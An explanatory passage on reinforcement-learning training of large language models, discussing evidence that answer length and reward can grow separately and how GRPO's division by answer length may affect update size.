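Experiments with much larger models also separate length from reward. Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) trained a one-trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning from a base model. Reward and answer length both rose steadily during the first 2,800 updates, much as they had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the team also doubled the maximum answer length every 800 updates, starting from about 4,000 tokens, so the maximum rose about eightfold over this period on a schedule that didn't depend on the reward.

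The team tested different token limits on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. A limit of about 32,000 tokens led to much longer answers than one of 16,000, but only a marginally higher reward. In another test, one required answer format made answers grow uncontrollably longer without improving the reward, while with a different format, the model learned to stop properly. The tests compared results after changing the limit or the format, and they show that length can grow for reasons that have little to do with success.

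Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems averaged 466 tokens before training and between 433 and 557 after, depending on the kind of training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median answer became shorter as two models trained. Some of their early answers were repetitive or ran out of tokens before reaching a result, so becoming more concise may have helped them succeed.

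In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues first trained without GRPO's length division, to encourage long reasoning, and added it later to stop answers from growing without limit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division for the same purpose. Both results could hold, because the division favours short correct answers as well as long wrong ones, and its overall effect may depend on the stage of training. Tang and colleagues also retrained the model on shortened answers and removed the KL penalty at about the same time, so their results don't isolate the division's effect.

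The division by answer length also determines whether longer answers could strengthen an update. Without it, the contributions of all the tokens in an answer add up. The contributions of successive sampled tokens have directions that are uncorrelated on average, so if they are similar in size, an answer ten times as long contributes an update about √10, or 3.2, times as large. With the division, its contribution shrinks to about a third. This is a derivation, not a published finding. Removing the division might therefore fix one bias but also allow success to produce larger updates through longer answers.

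Much of the extra size would be random noise rather than a stronger push towards high scores, and an optimiser such as Adam would remove some of it by rescaling. To test this route, an experimenter could train copies of a model under the same length limit, with and without the division, and measure how much each update changes the model's probabilities for stored passing and failing outputs. The experiments on reasoning length varied the limits, answer formats and training algorithms, but they didn't measure whether longer answers strengthened the next update's push towards high scores.
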